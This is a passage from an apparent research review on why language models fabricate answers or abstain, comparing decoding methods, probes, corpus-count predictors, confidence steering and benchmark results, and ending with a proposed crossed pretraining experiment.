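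The clearest test of whether such methods lead models to abstain is *Lost in Contrast* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which studied visual contrastive decoding (VCD) in models that answer questions about images. VCD favours words that become more likely when the model sees the original image instead of a distorted copy. With VCD, nine models abstained a total of three times in 21,816 replies about photographs of food.

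They also used 166 questions from blind people whose photographs did not contain the answer. The table gives the share on which each model abstained. CDA mixes the model's probabilities for answering with a separate set for abstaining. IP-VCD is the researchers' own method, and its prompt told the model to abstain when necessary.

| Model | Ordinary greedy decoding | DoLa | VCD | CDA | IP-VCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
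| Qwen2.5-VL | 23% | 19% | 13% | 60% | 79% |
| LLaVA-Mistral | 25% | 22% | 6% | 33% | 80% |
| MiniCPM-V2.6 | 11% | 10% | 4% | 54% | 69% |
| InternVL3.5 | 11% | 5% | 8% | 30% | 51% |
| Qwen3-VL | 16% | 16% | 15% | 57% | 70% |

DoLa and VCD did not increase abstention in any of these models, and usually reduced it. CDA and IP-VCD increased it a lot, but roughly a third to a half of their abstentions were on answerable questions.

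Adding the instruction to VCD doesn't fully solve its problem, because the distorted image often makes the model even more likely to abstain. Suppose the model gives "unknown" a probability of 40% and "toast" 30% with the clear image, and 60% and 20% with the distorted one. At its usual strength, VCD squares each answer's probability with the clear image and divides by its probability with the distorted one. "Unknown" then scores 0.4²/0.6 = 0.27 and "toast" scores 0.3²/0.2 = 0.45, so the model answers "toast". This happened with a photograph of beef carpaccio that LLaVA-Mistral had failed to identify in ten attempts.

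IP-VCD keeps the instruction out of the comparison between images, so the subtraction can't cancel its effect. With the same instruction, LLaVA-Mistral gave equally many correct answers under both methods, but VCD kept only half as many justified abstentions as IP-VCD, and almost all the ones it lost became wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues attribute the abstentions mainly to the instruction, so IP-VCD preserves a tendency to abstain more than it creates one. Gemma 3 barely responded to the instruction on the food photographs, and IP-VCD didn't help it there.

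Text methods that produce abstentions generally include an explicit rule for when to abstain. *When to Speak, When to Abstain* (2024), which introduced CDA, also tested the simple rule of abstaining when the entropy of the reply exceeds a threshold. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) has a model answer a question directly and again in smaller steps, and abstains if the answers differ. Kalai and colleagues used a similar check on SimpleQA. Rules based on disagreement can't catch an invented answer that the model repeats every time.

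*Truth-Aware Decoding* (2025) avoids that weakness by relying on an outside knowledge base. At each step, a checker marks the tokens consistent with the knowledge base. If their combined probability is too low, the system searches for more documents, and it abstains if these don't help. The system could block even a fabrication the model is confident in, if the knowledge base covers the subject.

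## Comparing the explanations on the same questions

Each explanation has experiments in its favour, but those experiments used different questions and often counted different outcomes. For example, document counts predict which facts a model gets right, while steering experiments measure how often it abstains. To choose between the explanations, researchers need to find questions on which the explanations predict different replies, and measure the rival predictors on those same questions.

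### Six kinds of question

To get definite predictions, we state each explanation more narrowly than its supporters usually do. Under the distribution shift explanation, a model is reliable on subjects and wording close to its training text and invents answers about anything far from it. Under the pretraining explanation, whether a model answers correctly depends on whether that text contained the particular answer or a pattern from which the model could infer it. Under the guessing explanation, the model was never rewarded for abstaining, so it always gives its best guess. Under the familiarity explanation, the model abstains unless it recognises the name or topic. If random sampling is the cause, errors should appear in some attempts at a question and not in others.

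| Question | Distribution shift | Pretraining | Reward for guessing | Familiarity gate | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An invented person, in ordinary wording | Fabricated | Fabricated | Fabricated | Abstained | Varies |
| An obscure detail about a famous person | Correct | Fabricated | Fabricated | Fabricated | Varies |
| A well-known fact in strange wording | Wrong | Correct | Correct | Correct | Mostly correct |
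| A common misconception | Correct | Wrong | Correct or wrong | Correct or wrong | Varies |
| A fact seen once in training | Fabricated | Correct or fabricated | Correct or fabricated | Abstained | Varies |
| A question nobody could answer | Abstained | Abstained | Fabricated | Depends on the topic | Varies |

"Wrong" marks errors that are not fabrications, because the model has the knowledge to answer.

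Distribution shift predicts a correct answer about the famous person because so much text mentions that person. If we counted only documents that give the detail itself, it would predict an error, but it would then hardly differ from the pretraining explanation. Misconceptions are familiar too, and a model may repeat them because its training text does. An ideal model would memorise a fact from a single mention, but real models often fail to. In ordinary text, questions nobody can answer often get the reply that nobody knows, so a model that imitates such text should abstain. A model trained only on solvable problems should answer anyway.

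Experiments described earlier come close to testing each row:

| Question | Closest test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| An invented person | Questions about invented Polish athletes | Bielik models almost always fabricated, while Gemma 4 12B abstained in every attempt on 24 of 42 |
| An obscure detail about a famous person | Claude 3.5 Haiku naming a paper by each of two researchers | It named a wrong paper for the famous one and abstained on the other |
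| A well-known fact in strange wording | Known facts under rare names, or after a misspelled introduction | Rare names caused more errors, but the introduction made little difference |
| A common misconception | Everyday questions with a tempting wrong answer | Error rates from 3.6% to 36.4%, depending on the model |
| A fact seen once | Small models trained on biographies with controlled repetition | More false statements as the share of singletons rose; abstention not measured |
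| A question nobody could answer | Word problems with missing information, before and after training on solvable ones | Abstention fell from 30% to 8% |

No explanation accounts for every row. Distribution shift explains the famous researcher and the tempting answers poorly, and strange wording only partly. The familiarity gate fails for the invented athletes in Bielik, because the model's activations marked the names as unfamiliar. The gate explanation depends on the further assumption that post-training has connected this signal to abstaining.

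The everyday questions come from Hu and colleagues, who wrote 500 of them around common word associations. Each has a tempting option that can't work, such as walking to the car wash to get a car cleaned. DeepSeek's model chose wrongly most often and Google's least often. The questions are only a rough substitute for misconceptions, since few people believe the tempting options would work.

"Strange wording" is also harder to define than it seems. Zhang and colleagues found that 44% of the five-token sequences in NQ-Open, a set of ordinary search questions, appear nowhere in the 1.3 trillion tokens of RedPajama. The missing sequences from their three question sets include phrases as plain as "asked king to send him". A test based on exact matches would therefore classify a lot of normal English as out of distribution.

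### Separate probes for novelty and hallucination

In *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect unfamiliar input and predict errors from Llama 2 7B's activations at the end of a query, before the model replied. To test for unfamiliar input, they asked for details of BBC news stories from 2020, which the model had probably seen in training, and from 2024, after its release. One probe distinguished the two with 80% accuracy. Other probes predicted whether a reply would be a hallucination, with an average accuracy of 84% over 15 kinds of task, including question answering, translation and summarisation.

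These results suggest that the activations carry information about both whether a query is new and whether the model will hallucinate, but they don't show how the two are related. The researchers used different queries to test each, so they couldn't check whether unseen stories led to more hallucinations, or whether knowing that a query was new would have improved the prediction of hallucination.

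The researchers compared the hallucination probes with the perplexity of the query, a rough measure of how unusual it is. Perplexity predicted hallucination with 92% accuracy in turning data into text, but only 50% in translation, where the probe reached 77%. The probes may have detected difficult queries as much as gaps in the model's own knowledge. When the researchers used Mistral 7B's activations to predict Llama 2's hallucinations in question answering, accuracy was 81.0%, compared with 82.6% using Llama 2's own activations. The automatic scoring compared replies with reference answers, so it would probably have counted "I don't know" as a hallucination.

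### A strong predictor that adds nothing

An example with invented numbers shows why researchers should measure both predictors on the same questions. Suppose a model lacks the answers to 1,000 questions, each about a different person. Many training documents mention 500 of these people, and few mention the other 500. The model's familiarity signal is active for 400 of the well-documented people and 100 of the others. It either fabricates or abstains, and fabricates this often:

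| | Signal active | Signal inactive | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many documents | 360 of 400 (90%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 370 of 500 (74%) |
| Few documents | 90 of 100 (90%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 130 of 500 (26%) |

The number of documents alone predicts fabrication with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.90 for the familiarity signal. Combining the two still gives 0.90, because among people with the same familiarity signal, the fabrication rate doesn't depend on the number of documents.

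The documents could still cause fabrication through the signal, if the model recognises a name because many documents mention it. To find out, researchers would have to vary the signal and the documents separately, holding the other fixed each time.

### Corpus counts and the model's uncertainty

Adding phrase counts to the model's own probabilities greatly improved Zhang and colleagues' predictions on NQ-Open, but part of that gain had little to do with knowledge. One branch of their decision tree identified 57 wrong replies from the frequency of the replies' two-token sequences. In the published examples from that branch, the model had merely repeated the label that comes before each question, so the counts had detected malformed replies.

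Corpus counts did much better in *QuCo-RAG*, where Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used them to decide when a model should consult Wikipedia. Their system searches the 4 trillion tokens of OLMo 2's training data. Before the model answers, the system checks how often the names in the question appear there. After each sentence, it checks whether the names linked in that sentence ever appear within 1,000 tokens of each other. If not, it looks for documents and has the model rewrite the sentence.

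Four rival systems used the model's probabilities or internal states to decide when to search. One of them assigned low uncertainty to the name of the wrong film director but high uncertainty to the "II" the model was copying from the question. On one set of questions that require combining several facts, OLMo 2 13B answered 28.5% correctly without documents, 29.7% with the best rival system and 41.7% when corpus counts were used.

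The check on pairs of names contributed more than the check on single names. Removing the check on pairs lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 5.1 points, while removing the check on single names lowered it by 2.5 points. This fits the finding by Kandpal and colleagues that a document has to mention both the subject and the answer to be useful. However, the check on pairs also triggered more searches, which may account for part of the difference.

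For names that appeared at most ten times in the corpus, two of the rival systems did hardly better than no search. Min and colleagues suggest that models lack a usable signal of uncertainty about rare names. But Cheang and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B's answer probabilities could be used to detect most of its errors about obscure subjects, so the weakness may lie in how the rival systems used the signal. The systems also wrote different search queries, so the comparison of predictors is imperfect. Because the score was accuracy after searching, the experiment concerns why a model lacks an answer and doesn't test why it answers anyway.

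Different estimates of uncertainty can also measure different things. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* compared 46 ways to estimate uncertainty on four benchmarks. The link between estimated uncertainty and hallucination was often weak, and it varied widely between models and kinds of hallucination.

The Bielik experiments help to explain why. Brzezinka also computed semantic entropy from five answers about each athlete. It separated well-known from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.83, clearly worse than measures of how concentrated the model's activity was. But it was better than those measures at separating right from wrong answers about well-known athletes, with an AUROC of up to 0.87. Recognising a name is different from having a stable answer, so one predictor can't replace the other.

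### Confidence as a predictor of abstention

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) compared predictors of whether a model abstains. They took 1,000 SimpleQA questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010, and made them multiple choice. GPT-4o first had to choose an answer. The researchers recorded its confidence as the probability it gave that answer, adjusted to improve calibration. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option for abstaining, and told the model that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did.

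The researchers fitted a formula for the probability of abstaining,

P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C × confidence + β_D × difficulty),

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and the β values are weights estimated from the data. They also tried other predictors. Pseudo-R² measures how much each one improves the fit, with 0 meaning not at all:

| Predictor | What it measures | Pseudo-R² alone |
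|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Adjusted probability of the chosen answer | 0.106 |
| Difficulty | How often GPT-4o was right in 20 runs with the options shuffled | 0.019 |
| Wording and topic | Ten numbers that summarise the question's text | 0.017 |
| Available sources | Overlap between the question and documents that a search finds | 0.005 |

Once the formula included confidence, neither difficulty nor available sources added anything significant, much like the document counts in the invented example. Raising confidence by 0.1 lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. But none of the predictors measured the training data, so distance from it could still matter. The formula also left most of the variation in abstention unexplained.

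GPT-4o didn't use its confidence very well either. When it had to choose, 63.7% of its answers were right. With the option to abstain, it was right on 30.0% of the questions, wrong on 13.4% and abstained on 56.6%. Abstaining on the same number at random would have left it right on about 27.6%, so its abstentions were only slightly better than random at avoiding errors. Its confidence separated right from wrong choices with an AUROC of 0.90, so abstaining on the questions where its confidence was lowest would have worked much better.

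Kumaran and colleagues then steered Gemma 3 27B along a direction for confidence. Their largest push was only 6% of the usual length of the activations, far smaller than those Ferrando and colleagues used. The results, converted here into shares of all questions, were:

| Steering | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong / (wrong + abstained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards low confidence | 20% | 14% | 67% | 17% |
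| Towards high confidence | 50% | 43% | 7% | 86% |

The questions and weights were the same in both conditions, so this is good evidence that an internal signal can determine whether the model answers. It is less clear that the signal represents confidence. The researchers found the direction by comparing questions according to the model's probability for its best answer minus its probability for abstaining, so the direction may partly represent an inclination to abstain. Choosing a wrong answer from a list also isn't quite fabrication, because the model didn't have to invent the answer.

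### Models with similar scores and different habits

Comparing finished models is a natural experiment, since the differences between them come from the companies that trained them rather than from the researchers. In tests by Kumaran and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of the questions that GPT-4o declined more than half the time. They left Llama out of the analysis for that reason, so their findings about confidence apply to models that already abstain fairly often.

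Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *KGHaluBench*, asked 25 models to describe people, businesses, paintings and other subjects drawn at random from Wikidata. Each question asked for about 200 words that included three details, such as a person's occupation, place of birth and children. An automatic filter separated abstentions from attempts, then compared each attempt with a description of the subject. It agreed with human judges 79% of the time. The table shows two pairs of models with similar shares of matching descriptions, with some figures calculated from the published rates:

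| Model | Matched the subject | Did not match | Abstained | Not matched / (not matched + abstained) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 30.0% | 31.2% | 49% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38.8% | 58.7% | 2.5% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.0% | 6.6% | 49.4% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 43.6% | 53.2% | 3.3% | 94% |

Each model answered 1,500 questions drawn the same way, so obscure subjects can't explain gaps this large. On the subjects they matched, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B also each got wrong or left out roughly 52% of the three details.

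Llama and Gemma had equal shares of matching descriptions, but they may not have equal knowledge. Llama matched the subject in 56% of the questions it attempted. If it had attempted every question with the same success, it would have scored well above Gemma. If it abstained only on subjects it couldn't describe, the two models knew roughly the same amount. The benchmark doesn't show which is true, because nobody asked Llama to guess on the questions it declined.

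Larger models recognised far more subjects but improved less on details. Among attempted replies, the share that failed to match the subject fell from 55% in the five smallest models to about 12% in the larger commercial ones. The share of wrong or missing details fell from about 52% to 27%. A familiarity gate would fail to prevent fabrication when a model recognises a subject but lacks the details.

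Frontier models still differ greatly in how often they abstain. For the October 2026 version of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis calculates a net score by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and had a net score of 46, so it was wrong on about 22% and gave a partial answer or none on the other 10%. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, was therefore about 69%.

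Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. If a is its accuracy, these two figures imply

a − 0.11 × (1 − a) = 0.54,

which makes a about 59% and the share of wrong answers about 5%. Fable 5.1 gave more right answers than Carbon but more than four times as many wrong ones. It would come out ahead only if a wrong answer cost less than about half a point.

A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. In 2025, Jackson and colleagues reported a rate of 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, which answered only 16% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 and GPT-5 answered more than twice as many correctly but had much higher hallucination rates.

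Successive versions of one model can differ in the same way. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 but had a slightly lower net score. This looks more like a lower threshold for answering than an increase in knowledge.

These comparisons are hard to reconcile with any explanation based only on the question. They don't show which part of training matters, because the models differ in pretraining data, fine-tuning examples and rewards.

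### Rare names and circular labels

Besides appearing less often, rare names are often split into several tokens, while common names are often left whole. In the smaller Bielik models, the names of well-known athletes averaged 3.2 tokens and those of invented athletes 3.9. Brzezinka found that the number of tokens alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.68 in these models and 0.61 in the larger ones, which split names differently.

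A probe for familiarity could therefore partly be detecting how many tokens a name has. Token length can't be the main explanation in Bielik, because token counts did no better than chance for writers and musicians, and the familiarity measures still scored at least 0.95. But the problem could be worse in studies that don't match the names for length.

Kang, Gekhman, Ferrando and their colleagues all labelled a fact as unknown when the model failed to produce it. This gives the model's confidence an unfair advantage over document counts in predicting the labels, because the confidence and the failures come from the same probabilities.

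The labels can also be wrong. One failure doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing, as the rewording experiment by Kim and colleagues showed, but repeated attempts give a model more chances to guess correctly. A model with a 5% chance of guessing a footballer's birthplace has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of being right at least once in ten independent attempts.

### A crossed experiment

A decisive experiment would avoid both problems by adding invented facts to an open training corpus. Before pretraining, researchers would invent several thousand people and randomly assign each to one of four conditions: no documents, 100 documents that never mention a birthday, one document with the birthday, or 100 documents with it. Random assignment would balance name lengths across conditions, and the corpus would determine which birthdays the model could have learned.

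They would then train two assistants from the same base model, using questions about other people. One reward would treat abstentions as errors, and the other would score them 0, as in the experiments by Kang and colleagues. Each assistant would answer every birthday question with greedy decoding and with sampling. The researchers would leave the familiarity signal alone, raise it to its usual level for well-documented names, or lower it to its usual level for absent ones. Staying within these levels would avoid the extreme changes to the signal that Che and Li criticised.

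This gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48 conditions but needs only one pretraining run and two rounds of post-training, because decoding and steering happen while the model runs. The most useful comparison is between people with no documents and people with 100 documents but no birthday. The training data doesn't include the birthday in either case, so any difference must come from the documents about the person.

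| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Distribution shift | More fabrications about people with no documents, even with the familiarity signal at the same level |
| Pretraining | The base model errs about equally often on both groups, and less often once a document gives the birthday |
| Reward for guessing | Most fabrications become abstentions when abstaining scores 0 |
| Familiarity gate | More fabrications about people with 100 documents but no birthday, and no difference once the signal is at the same level |
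| Random sampling | Greedy decoding removes most fabrications |

Several of these results could occur together, and one mechanism could hide another. Suppose the fabrication rates with greedy decoding and no steering were:

| Reward | No documents | 100 documents, no birthday |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions count as errors | 99% | 99% |
| Abstentions score 0 | 10% | 60% |

The assistant in the top row never abstains, so a gate has nothing to control, and testing that assistant alone would wrongly suggest that familiarity makes no difference. Testing only the assistant in the bottom row would show a large effect of familiarity, but not that the effect depends on the reward. The next step would be to raise the signal for people with no documents. If their rate rose from 10% to about 60%, the signal would account for the whole difference between the groups. If the rate stayed at 10%, the signal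 would merely accompany whatever makes the model answer.

Questions about birthdays test only arbitrary facts. To test strange wording, the researchers could choose people whose birthdays appear in 100 documents each, then ask about them using odd phrasing or an alias that appears only once in the corpus. If a model answered the ordinary question correctly but failed the altered one, the error would depend on the wording, since the number of documents giving the birthday is the same for both questions.
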